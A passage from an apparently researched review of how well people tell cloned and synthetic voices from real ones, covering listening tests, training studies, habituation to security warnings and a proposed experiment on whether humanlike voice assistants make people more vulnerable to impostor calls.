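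Nobody had told these listeners that some of the voices were synthetic. They had never met the speakers, and they compared each clip with one they had heard seconds before, not with a memory of the speaker's voice. The result is good evidence that the clones were close copies, but we can't infer from it how often a mother would mistake a clone of her daughter's voice for the real one.

A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether each voice was human. They had heard two real and two synthetic examples and knew that some clips were fake, but not that half were. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, with a very slight bias towards answering "human". One in five listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

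Listeners found it easier to tell whether a voice was human when clips were longer, and when the speech was free rather than read aloud. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for read sentences, 77% for free speech and 83% for clips that combined the two, although these differences were not statistically significant. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a doubtful caller talking by asking open-ended questions. That could work, but a longer conversation also gives a fraudster more time to persuade. In the identity task, listeners answered "same speaker" more often when clips were longer. The analysis pooled real pairs with cloned ones, so it is unclear whether the clones became more convincing.

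### Older and newer voice generators

Listeners had done better against weaker software. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English or Mandarin with clips of 2 to 11 seconds. In each language, all the real clips came from one woman reading aloud, and the fakes came from VITS, a publicly available model trained on her recordings. The researchers described VITS as an older approach. Listeners who heard one clip at a time recognised 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two languages.

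The scores for real voices in the two experiments are almost identical, at 68% and 67%. The whole gap is in the scores for synthetic voices, where one would expect better software to make a difference. However, this compares only two studies, which used different speakers and listeners.

Mai and colleagues had other participants listen to the same sentence twice, once from the woman and once from the model, and pick the fake. They were right 86% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, and signal detection theory predicts about 78% accuracy in this format for listeners as sensitive as the one-clip group. The rest of the gain probably came from having a real version of the same sentence to compare with. A mother who gets a call in what sounds like her daughter's voice has only her memory of that voice to compare it with, not a recording of her daughter saying the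 same words.

Listeners could hear the flaws in those older fakes, but no one person heard them reliably. When the researchers averaged many people's answers to each clip, the averages separated real from fake far better than individuals did, but someone who answers a phone call has to judge the voice alone.

Early reviews could only combine results from systems of this generation. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) covered 56 papers on fake images, text, video and audio, with 86,155 participants. In the preprint, *As good as chance*, average accuracy was 62% for audio, the highest of the four media. Because the interval around that figure, 38% to 83%, includes 50%, the researchers counted audio detection as no better than chance. But the audio estimate rests on only eight results. The wide interval mainly shows how much the studies disagreed, and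 it is also compatible with listeners catching most fakes.

Recent listening tests may still use old synthetic voices. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* describes a public quiz from the *Bot or Not?* project, in which players judge 15 clips of three to five seconds each. By July 2026, the average score over 1,681 attempts was 69.8%. But all the clips come from ASVspoof 2019, a collection made to test automatic detectors, so the quiz measures how well people in 2026 recognize synthetic speech from 2019. Players also volunteer, and some do the quiz as part of their training.

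Listeners mostly score lower in tests with commercial cloning software. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 80 clips of about ten seconds to 28 native Spanish speakers, nearly all of whom knew no Japanese. Half the clips were ElevenLabs clones, each chosen as the best of at least three versions. Overall accuracy was 60%. Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes tests in which clones could sound as real as human voices. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech.

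The table gives d′ and c for the three experiments that reported separate scores for real and synthetic clips. The calculation uses group averages, so the values are approximate. A positive c means listeners tended to answer "human".

| Test | Generator | Synthetic clips recognised | Real clips recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, one clip at a time | VITS | 73.0% | 67.8% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
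| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | ElevenLabs | 71.1% | 77.5% | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Same, Spanish audiobooks | ElevenLabs | 51.4% | 62.6% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Same, Japanese interviews | ElevenLabs | 48.9% | 65.5% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Same, Japanese audiobooks | ElevenLabs | 53.6% | 51.8% | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The last four rows come from the same listeners and the same cloning software, yet d′ ranges from near zero to the highest value in the table. The type of speech and its language made more difference than the change from VITS to ElevenLabs. López-Jareño and colleagues think the software copies audiobooks better because reading aloud has fewer hesitations and a more even rhythm than spontaneous speech. Fraudsters may therefore be harder to catch when a cloned voice reads a prepared message than when it holds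 a conversation.

Understanding the language helped in Spanish interviews, but it can also let the content of speech influence judgement. In a study reported by the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026), what a voice said affected how human it sounded, but only when listeners understood the language, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human or machine?*. People who knew no German could still generally tell human voices from artificial ones in German, which fits poorly with the near-chance scores for Japanese. Mai and colleagues found no difference between English and Mandarin, but their participants were fluent in the language they heard, so the result doesn't settle whether understanding the language helps.

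### The cues listeners rely on

Barrington and colleagues asked participants afterwards how they had decided. Those judging whether a voice was human most often mentioned inflection and accent, while those judging identity mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise.

Some of these features do accompany real speech. Six recordings were classified correctly by every listener who heard them. All six were real, and five were unscripted. They contained background noise, the click of an opening mouth, and several "ums". But across the whole set, the amount of background noise did not significantly affect performance, although participants mentioned it 79 times. The researchers advise ignoring the noise and listening to the voice. This is sensible on a phone call, since a real caller may be in a quiet room and a fraudster can play traffic noise behind a cloned voice.

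Listening closely to the voice is also unreliable. When Mai and colleagues' participants explained their answers in their own words, those who were right named the same features as those who were wrong: pauses, tone and intonation. English speakers also often mentioned breathing, while Mandarin speakers mentioned cadence and fluency. A listener may take a pause as a machine's error or as a sign that a person is thinking. Lancaster University's researchers distinguish cues that persuade listeners from cues that separate human speech from synthetic speech. They warn that human speech can contain flat intonation and odd pacing, and that synthetic speech can avoid them.

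These results cast some doubt on the FBI's tip to listen closely to a caller's tone. Participants were already listening closely, with nothing else to do and no one pressing them for money. In Mai and colleagues' study, they could replay each clip as often as they liked, but neither replaying nor taking more time improved their accuracy.

Listeners' confidence only partly predicts their accuracy. López-Jareño and colleagues found that listeners who felt sure were more often right in Spanish, but found no clear relationship in Japanese. Erscoi and Kinnunen's participants were systematically overconfident. These results are compatible, because a person can be right more often when she feels sure and still be wrong more often than she expects.

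### Does it help to know the speaker?

Tests with strangers' voices may poorly predict how well people judge calls from supposed relatives. A father knows how his son laughs and which words he mumbles, and cloning software sometimes misses such habits. The few experiments on familiar voices have had mixed results on whether this knowledge helps, and all of them asked listeners to judge whether a voice was human.

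The earliest and most encouraging result comes from *Hello, It's Me*, the 2021 study that also tested a synthetic interviewer. According to López-Jareño and colleagues' summary, the 200 people it surveyed told artificial voices from real ones about 50% of the time when they did not know the speaker and about 80% of the time when they did. Voices cloned with 2021 software may have had flaws that anyone who knew the speaker would notice.

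López-Jareño and colleagues found no such advantage with ElevenLabs clones. Participants said whether they knew the celebrity's voice in each clip from a Spanish interview. Accuracy was 76.7% for known voices and 73.9% for unknown ones, and the difference was not significant. However, the experiment had only 28 listeners and ten Spanish celebrities, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

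Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster, suspects that familiarity with a voice can make clones of it harder to detect. Her preliminary findings appear in an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. In a study of 120 participants, listeners recognised 63% of the synthetic clips of Donald Trump as synthetic, but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a technology presenter with a smaller following. She suggests that a well-known voice reminds listeners of what they think about the person, which distracts them from the sound. One participant, for example, called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

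A comparison of two celebrities is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity. The Trump clones may have been better, or his way of speaking may be easier to copy. The percentages also cover only the synthetic clips, so they can't show whether listeners were worse at telling Trump's real voice from a clone or more willing to call any recording of him genuine.

Another test is under way with a voice most British listeners know. In August 2026, University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced a project with the University of Southampton in which members of the public will compare real recordings of the actor with his AI replica. The announcement reports no results. ElevenLabs created the replica under licence, so it may well be better than a clone a criminal could make from a holiday video.

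Most people know the voices of actors and politicians only from performances and interviews, but know a sister's voice from everyday conversation. McVean plans to test the voices of friends and family next, and López-Jareño and colleagues recommend the same for research on phone scams. Researchers could usefully ask those listeners "Is this her?" as well as "Is this a machine?", because a relative's habits of speech bear more directly on who is calling than on whether the voice is synthetic.

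### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

Listening tests have found that people detect 73% of synthetic voices, 61%, or about half. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) counts 12 earlier papers on how well people tell real speech from fake. It assumes that accuracy depends on the listener, the speaker, what is said, and how the voice was synthesised. The tests also differ in clip length, sound quality, the share of fakes and the scoring method.

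Studies have produced contradictory results on whether longer clips are easier to judge. Barrington and colleagues found that they were. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, each additional second raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and an earlier study that they cite had found shorter clips easier. Some of Barrington's recordings lasted most of a minute, while Mai's longest clip lasted 11 seconds. A scam call can last much longer than either.

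A bad line could hide the flaws in a clone or make a real voice sound artificial, but most of these experiments used clean recordings. The Lancaster quiz includes synthetic clips of phone, internet and studio quality, and separately sorts them by how convincing the voice is, so its data can show whether a bad line makes an unconvincing fake harder to detect.

The figures depend on the share of fakes. About half the clips in the main experiments were synthetic, whereas cloned callers are rare. If someone with the average scores from Berkeley received 1,000 calls, 10 of them from clones, she would suspect about 6 of the clones and about 323 of the 990 real callers. Fewer than 2% of her suspicions would be right. Her overall accuracy would be 67%, compared with 99% for someone who never suspected any caller.

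That calculation assumes that she answers as she did in the laboratory, but people may answer differently when fakes are rare. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) varied the proportion of fabricated speeches and found no significant effect on how well participants told them from real ones. However, everyone in such a test is looking for fakes, and political speeches by well-known people offer clues besides the voice.

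Listeners' tendency to favor answering "real" or "fake" also affects the scores, so a percentage for fakes means little without the percentage for real voices. In Müller's comparison of 2021 with 2026, for example, the score for genuine recordings fell while the score for fakes barely changed.

Researchers also measure success differently. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed studies of all kinds of deepfake and found that the variety of performance measures made results hard to compare. Mai and colleagues' results vary by measure even within one paper. Half their participants heard five labelled fakes before the test, which raised scores by about four percentage points on a measure that gives more credit for confident correct answers than for hesitant ones. With those examples, the predicted score for a single clip of average length was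 still only 52%, although 70% of answers were correct among all listeners who judged single clips.

Because of these differences, the studies can't show whether humanlike assistants have made people worse at spotting fakes. Listeners recognised 73% of fakes in the study published in 2023 and 61% in the one from 2024. Assistants came to sound more human in the meantime, but the fakes also improved, and that alone could explain the fall. To see whether the public has changed, researchers would need to play the same recordings to comparable people in different years. Testing whether assistants caused any change would also require people with different amounts of exposure to them.

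Listening tests have a further limitation that better recordings wouldn't remove. As in the lie-detection experiments, being asked the question makes people suspicious. If assistants do harm by making people less likely to wonder whether a voice is real, a test that asks them to judge it will miss most of the harm.

### Age, and experience with assistants

One line of research did ask participants how much they used voice assistants, to help explain why older adults find synthetic speech harder to recognise. In the original finding, reported by the Canadian ageing research centre Baycrest (2023), its scientist Björn Herrmann found that people of about 60 rated AI voices as more natural than people of about 30 did, and were less able to tell them from human ones. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute have also repeatedly found that older adults hear computer-generated voices as more human.

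Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, tried to explain why older adults are worse than younger ones at telling synthetic voices from human ones. They used generic AI voices from Google's WaveNet, not clones, and matched their pitch and speed to those of human speakers. In the first experiment, 58 younger adults and 60 aged 54 to 79 typed out each sentence and then judged whether a person or a computer had spoken it. The analysis included only sentences they had typed perfectly, so mishearing words did not explain the older group's lower d′, a measure of how well listeners tell the two kinds of voice apart. Older listeners called synthetic voices human more often than younger ones did, but the two groups did equally well on real voices. The age difference remained when another 53 people judged the voice before typing, so forgetting how the voice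 had sounded did not explain it either.

Hearing loss might have explained the younger listeners' advantage, because it usually affects high frequencies first and synthetic speech has less detail there. The researchers therefore removed everything above 4 kHz for about half the participants in the first experiment. If younger listeners had been relying on those frequencies, they should have lost their advantage, but d′ did not change significantly in either group. Traditional phone lines cut off at about the same frequency, so this loss may not by itself make a synthetic caller harder to recognise, though real lines also add noise and compression.

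A second experiment, with 161 people, suggested that prosody plays a role. Participants heard an actor say neutral words in angry, sad, happy and other tones of voice, and named the emotion. Those who did this well also had a higher d′ for telling human from synthetic speech, whatever their age. Age still made a difference after the analysis accounted for this, so prosody explains only part of the age difference. This is a little worrying, given how much work companies put into making synthetic voices emotionally expressive.

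Participants in both experiments also rated their experience with systems such as Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri from 0 to 10. The ratings did not differ significantly between age groups, so experience could not explain why the older group did worse. In the second experiment, participants who reported more experience were no better or worse at recognising synthetic speech, after accounting for age, hearing and skill with emotions.

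This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that everyday use of assistants makes people either better or worse at telling synthetic voices from human ones. Participants rated their own experience on a single question, and all of them did paid tasks online, so the older ones were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. The assistants they had used were mainly the Alexa and Siri of early 2024 or before, which did not laugh or hesitate as later voices did. Herrmann and Cui also compared experience only with sensitivity (d′), whereas habituation would be expected to affect response bias (c).

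## Experiments on prior exposure and training

Herrmann and Cui had to rely on people's own ratings of how much they used assistants, and people who talk to Alexa every day may differ in other ways from people who never do. Experiments avoid both problems because the researchers decide who hears what. But the experiments on synthetic voices cover about an hour of listening, whereas the worry about humanlike assistants is about months or years of exposure. Researchers have run longer experiments on computer security warnings, which people also stop noticing.

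### Recent listening changes what sounds human

Queen Mary University of London's announcement about realistic clones is based on three experiments from October 2024. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human voices to three groups of 50 native English speakers living in the UK. One group also heard 40 generic AI voices, made with ElevenLabs' design tool and matched to the human speakers for gender and accent. The second group also heard 40 clones, each based on about four minutes of one speaker's recordings. The third group heard all 120 voices. Each voice read one sentence, and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings. Listeners knew that some voices were not human and had to decide whether each one was.

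| Voices in the test | Human voices called human | Generic AI voices called human | Clones called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | 41% | – |
| Human and clones | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could tell people from generic AI voices fairly well (d′ = 1.30), but with clones their d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from zero. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) later played the same clones and human recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Even after hearing eight labelled examples and answering practice questions with feedback, these listeners averaged only 54% correct (d′ = 0.20), and their confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

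The paper by Lavan and colleagues reports a d′ of 2.93 for generic AI voices in the group that heard all three kinds of voice, but this figure does not fit the paper's percentages and needs correcting. The d′ of 0.13 for clones does fit. Listeners in this group judged 72% of human voices and 39% of generic AI voices to be human, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 (0.58 + 0.28). With the criterion printed for the same comparison, a d′ of 2.93 would mean that listeners took only about 2% of the generic voices for human. Averaging each listener's own d′ can give a somewhat higher figure than the group's percentages do, but not one more than three times as high.

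As the table shows, listeners accepted the same recordings of real people as human 81% of the time when they heard them among generic AI voices, but 62% of the time among clones. Lavan and colleagues think that listeners compared the real voices with the others they heard, so a real person sounded especially real next to a slightly artificial voice, while a very good clone made listeners doubt their own judgment.

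The same contrast made clones more convincing. The share that listeners called human rose from 58% to 70% when the test also included the less convincing generic voices. Listeners were no worse at telling clones from people, since d′ was close to zero both times, but they were more inclined to answer "human" (c rose from 0.29 to 0.65, assuming a positive value means a leaning towards "human"). This is weak support for the idea that robotic assistants would make good clones more believable, because the groups also differed in prior exposure. People in the two smaller tests had rated every voice three times before classifying it, compared with once in the combined test, and the extra listening may have made them more doubtful.

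The listeners who heard the most humanlike synthetic voices became warier, and rejected 38% of the real people as fake. Habituation would have made them less wary, so none of these results are habituation. The listeners were also comparing voices heard minutes apart, just after the researchers had told them that some were fake. The researchers did not retest them the next day, when the comparison voices would no longer have been fresh in their minds. An effect of assistants would have to last until an ordinary phone call and appear when nobody had mentioned AI.

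The trust ratings may be more relevant to ordinary calls, because Lavan and colleagues collected them before telling listeners that some voices were synthetic. On a scale from 0 to 100, listeners rated generic AI voices 57.9 for trustworthiness on average and human voices 53.8, a small but statistically significant difference. In the separate comparison of voice clones with human voices, clones averaged 58.9 and human voices 57.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Listeners also rated the generic voices much more dominant than the human ones (58.1 against 40.4).

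This result fits poorly with the habituation argument, which assumes that an unfamiliar synthetic voice makes people slightly wary. Listeners found the synthetic voices, if anything, more trustworthy than real people, though they later recognised them as artificial 59% of the time. Perhaps years of Alexa and Siri had already removed the wariness, or perhaps it never existed. The test sentence was also about rainbows, which gave listeners no reason to be wary, and the same voice might be rated much less trustworthy if it asked for a bank transfer.

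### Twelve minutes of labelled voices

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short lesson helps people detect synthetic speech in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. The 30 participants were native Mandarin speakers aged 20 to 32. Three people the participants did not know recorded sentences and a story, and the researchers cloned each voice in two ways with GPT-SoVITS, a free program. The basic clones imitated a short sample of the speaker. To make the fine-tuned clones, which were closer copies, the researchers first trained the program further on the speaker's recording of *Little Red Riding Hood*.

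Participants judged whether a person or an AI was speaking in each of 297 recorded sentences. They then spent about 12 minutes listening to nine stories of about 90 seconds each, with the speaker labeled as human or AI. Afterward, they judged 297 recordings of new sentences.

| Comparison | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Human voices and all clones | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Human voices and basic clones | 0.51 | 0.76 |
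| Human voices and fine-tuned clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |

For a listener with no bias toward either answer, the change in the top row would raise accuracy from about 58% to 61%. None of the three gains was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the overall effect of training came close (p = 0.057). With only 30 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But it had no control group that took both tests without the lesson, so even the small gain might come from practice. The gain was smallest for the fine-tuned clones, which a careful fraudster would use.

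The lesson had a much clearer effect on which answer people preferred. Afterwards they were much more likely to say "AI", whether the voice was real or synthetic. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have learned from the labels that two-thirds of the voices were synthetic and adjusted their answers, or they may have begun to notice real acoustic differences. Either way, someone who applied this lesson in daily life would suspect more cloned voices, but would also suspect real relatives more often.

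If participants did pick up on the proportion of AI voices, that would be an example of the prevalence effect, and the results of listening tests would depend partly on the mixture the experimenter chose. Groh and colleagues found that the share of fakes had no effect on how well people detected fabricated political speeches, but people can become more or less inclined to answer "fake" without getting better or worse at detection. Lavan and colleagues recommend that studies of fraud use a realistic proportion of AI voices.

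Yang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) during both tests. They estimated how closely the activity followed changes in the speech's loudness at each delay up to half a second. Before the lesson, they found no significant difference between the responses to human and cloned speech. After it, the responses differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. They conclude that the auditory system adapted to the clones faster than the participants' judgements did.

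The human recordings gave the brain a difference to detect. Their loudness fluctuated more strongly than that of either type of clone at roughly 5 to 12 times per second, the rate of changes that go with syllables and single speech sounds. But the evidence that training caused the new brain responses is weaker than it appears. The researchers tested each session separately, and finding a difference in one session but not the other does not establish that the training caused it. By the second test, participants had also spent most of an hour with the same three speakers. Two other analyses of the same brain recordings, one of the strength of brain rhythms and one of the pattern across the scalp, found no reliable difference between human and cloned speech in either session.

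*Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices*, another EEG study, suggests that the brain may tell the two apart without training. Participants had to memorise speakers' names and paid no special attention to whether the voices were synthetic. Their brain activity still differed between human and cloned voices within 134 to 176 milliseconds, long before it differed between confident and doubtful tones of voice. The researchers take this as a sign that intonation matters less to detection than listeners say it does. They could not determine which acoustic features the brain was responding to, so training cannot yet focus on those features. The difference in brain activity would also help someone who receives an impersonation call only if it changed their decision.

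Other attempts to teach listeners have had similarly small effects. Sun and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that brief training on cues gives modest gains. Müller found that players of his listening game improved over successive rounds, and Mai and colleagues found that labelled examples improved listeners' scores by a few points.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos, some with fake sound, some with fake pictures and some with both. After each answer, they learned whether the video was real. They then judged the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, and from 59.5% to 68.2% with a different set of 40 videos. People missed fewer fakes without rejecting more real videos, but the test can't show whether they had become more sensitive to fakes or just remembered the answers. Someone with a perfect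 memory would have scored 100% without learning anything about fakes in general. Even after this feedback, people got almost a third of the answers wrong.

### Why training works better for faces

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a short lesson in spotting AI-generated faces, then tested them on faces they had not seen before. All 45 improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control study, in which people took the test twice without training, ruled out practice as the explanation.

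Trainees saw a face labelled human or AI and rated it on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The training takes about half an hour, according to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated it online with new participants, who improved just as much, according to *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026). MacLaurin puts the gain at nearly 30 per cent, which is consistent with a near doubling if accuracy started around 30% and the gain is in percentage points.

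Researchers at the University of Southampton had similar success with a programme called DISCERN-AI. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with a total of 661 people. Participants did worse than chance without the training and better than chance with it, even 20 days later. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the training takes 15 to 20 minutes and teaches people that a familiar, well-proportioned face is more likely to be artificial and a memorable one more likely to be real, the reverse of what most people assume. Trainees caught more fakes and made fewer false alarms, so they had not just become more suspicious.

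Differences in accuracy before training probably explain much of the contrast between faces and voices. People who score below chance on faces must be detecting a real difference between the two kinds of face, since guessing would give 50%. They are mislabeling that difference, and a lesson can tell them to swap the labels. Listeners in the clone experiments were close to chance, with a d′ of 0.1 or 0.2. They had no strong mistaken impression to correct, so a lesson would have to teach them to hear something new.

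There may be exceptions, such as Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners, who did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Clones also share a weakness with artificial faces. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that image generators drift towards the average face, and Sun and colleagues say cloning software drifts towards the average speaker. Researchers could adapt the face training to voices by having people rate labelled clips for distinctiveness and expressiveness. Early evidence is discouraging, though, because Ivory and colleagues' listeners gave real voices and clones almost identical ratings for how much they would stand out in a crowd.

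Ivory and colleagues gave the participants in their voice test a face test as well, and found no statistically significant link between the two scores. Participants averaged 65% on faces, and scores on one test explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the other. The study didn't train anyone, so it can't rule out that learning to recognise artificial faces would help people recognise artificial voices on the phone, but it gives no reason to expect this.

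What people learn may not even carry over to faces from other software. Both training programmes used faces from the StyleGAN family of image generators, and Dawel has said that the next step is to find out whether the training works with others. When Ivory and colleagues used faces from the newer Adobe Firefly, participants found the artificial faces slightly *more* distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what both programmes teach. DISCERN-AI also tells people to ignore smooth skin, yet participants who said they had relied on it did better with the Firefly faces.

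Lessons about visible mistakes have become outdated in the same way. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested a lesson on errors such as misaligned teeth and mismatched earrings, followed by practice with feedback. Trained participants did better than untrained ones, but the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that after training, accuracy was only 51% for typical viewers and 64% for super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces. A fraudster can switch to new software in an afternoon, and the public would need a new lesson each time.

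Twelve minutes of labelled speech barely improved people's ability to detect clones of the same three speakers, so casual conversation with a humanlike assistant seems unlikely to help them much in detecting a clone of someone else made with other software. An assistant also exposes people to only one voice from one company, whereas the successful face training used many labelled examples of real and synthetic faces and drew attention to specific differences between them.

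### How people stop noticing security warnings

Computer security offers the best evidence on habituation, because researchers in that field have followed people for weeks and recorded what they did as well as what they said. Attention starts to fall almost at once. In a brain-imaging study whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, activity in the brain's visual areas dropped dramatically when people saw a warning a second time. Neuroscientists call this drop repetition suppression. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) treat it as the neural counterpart of habituation in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

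*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined a laboratory experiment with a longer one on people's own phones. In the laboratory, the researchers scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered between days. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

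In the phone experiment, participants installed and evaluated three apps every day for 15 days (Medical Xpress, 2018). Each time they chose an app, a warning listed the permissions it requested, some of them risky. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw designs that varied. Both groups heeded the warnings less over time. At the end, nearly 80% of the group that saw varied designs were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of the other group, according to *Tuning out security warnings*, a university article about the study from the Fox School of Business.

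A permission warning alerts people to a possible problem and requires a decision, while a humanlike assistant's voice is just the way it talks. The voice may not cause any alarm that people could learn to ignore, as the trust ratings from Lavan and colleagues suggest. An assistant also says something new every time, which makes it more like the changing warnings than the fixed ones. The results on warnings apply more directly to the anti-fraud messages that banks show before a transfer. A customer who sees the same message about impostors every time she pays her rent will probably stop reading it.

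A follow-up, *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), is more relevant to the question about assistants because it tested whether getting used to something harmless makes people ignore something dangerous. In an online experiment, people repeatedly saw an ordinary notification unrelated to security, then a single security warning. Those who had got used to the notification paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it, although they had never seen the warning before. The researchers attribute this to generalisation, the spread of habituation to similar things, rather than to tiredness. The effect was stronger the more the warning looked and felt like the notification.

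A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, reports three more experiments, two of them in the field and one with brain imaging. It found that designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different action.

If voices work in the same way, the risk depends on how closely a caller's voice resembles an AI voice the listener is used to. A customer used to her bank's assistant would become less alert to any stranger with a similar voice, even one claiming to be from the tax office, but not to a clone of her son's voice.

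The comparison assumes that habituation to an assistant's voice would carry over to a fraudster's similar voice, which nobody has tested. In the online experiment, the notification and the warning were both boxes that interrupted people at a screen, and the obvious response was to click them away. An assistant answers when its user speaks to it, whereas a fraudster calls uninvited, so people may keep the two situations apart even when the voices are alike. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment. Participants would hear many harmless messages in one synthetic voice, then a single suspicious request in the same voice, a different synthetic voice or a human one. If habituation spreads between voices, people should question the request least often when the voice is the same.

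### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of humanlike assistants directly, researchers would have to randomly assign half the participants an assistant with a humanlike voice and the other half one that sounds plainly artificial. Both would run on the same software and give the same answers. After two or three months, each participant would get an unexpected call from a simulated impostor, who might claim to be from a delivery firm and ask for harmless information, such as a code the researchers had sent earlier. The main result would be whether participants refused or checked who was calling.

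The researchers could not remind participants about scams just before the call, because that would create the suspicion the experiment is meant to measure. Participants would have to agree at the start to receive unannounced calls at some point in the coming months, and the researchers would have to explain everything afterwards. The call would surprise each participant only once, so each would supply a single yes-or-no answer, and the experiment would need many participants.

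Suppose that 60% of people with the artificial assistant resist the impostor, and that the humanlike one lowers this to 55%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.60 and 0.55, the result is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group. A fall from 60% to 50% would need only about 385 per group. Small studies can therefore rule out a large fall but not a five-point one, which would still matter a great deal across a whole population.

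An experiment in which all 3,060 people get a call from an impostor could not show whether the humanlike assistant had changed people's judgement or only their general level of trust. Some participants would also have to get an honest call, for example from a real delivery firm. If people with humanlike assistants trusted both kinds of caller more, they might simply have become more trusting, but if they trusted the impostor more and the honest caller less, they would have become worse at telling the two apart. Adding an equal number of honest calls would bring the total to about 6,120 people, before allowing for dropouts.

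The caller's voice matters too. If habituation spreads through similarity, an impostor who sounds like the participant's own assistant should fool the most people. Calls in a human voice would show whether the assistant had made people more trusting in general. A clone of a relative's voice would test the case that most worries the public, but the relative would have to consent. A fake emergency would be cruel, so the caller could ask for something trivial, such as the name of a restaurant. Detecting a five-point difference would take a separate 1,530 people per group for each comparison, so the researchers would probably have to choose one or two.

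A listening test would help explain the result, but it has to come after the call because it would put everyone on guard. Participants would judge whether voices were human, using clips from software none of them had used, to measure each person's sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). If humanlike assistants lowered resistance to the impostor but left both measures unchanged, they would have affected how people respond to a voice rather than how they judge whether it is human.

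The two groups might not use their assistants equally. Sesame argues that people tire of a flat voice. If so, the group with the artificial-sounding assistant will talk to it less. The researchers should still compare everyone by assigned group, because heavier use is part of the effect of deploying a voice people enjoy more. In a second version, they could ask participants to have a fixed number of conversations a week, to separate the effect of the voice's sound from the effect of the amount of use.

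Researchers also can no longer recruit people who have never heard a humanlike synthetic voice. Participants with the artificial-sounding assistant would still hear humanlike voices in videos, in shops and on customer-service lines, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding one more. That effect could be small even if the arrival of such voices changed public habits a great deal. The experiment would also not test the argument from lost cue validity, which depends on how many honest organisations phone people with artificial-sounding voices. To test that, the researchers could have an artificial-sounding agent give some participants regular, genuine reminders, perhaps about their study appointments, before the impostor rings.

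## Changes in public judgement from 2021 to 2026

Without such an experiment, the closest thing to a measure of change in the public's judgement is an online listening game that researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, have run twice. In the original game, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), visitors to a website heard one clip at a time, as often as they liked, and decided whether it was authentic or fake. The site then showed them the right answer and how the detection program they were playing against had classified the clip.

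Müller later repeated the game with a colleague, Wei Herng Choong. They collected answers in 2025 and 2026, using the same interface and method of choosing clips but new recordings, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Clips judged | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Voice generators | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
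| Genuine recordings recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
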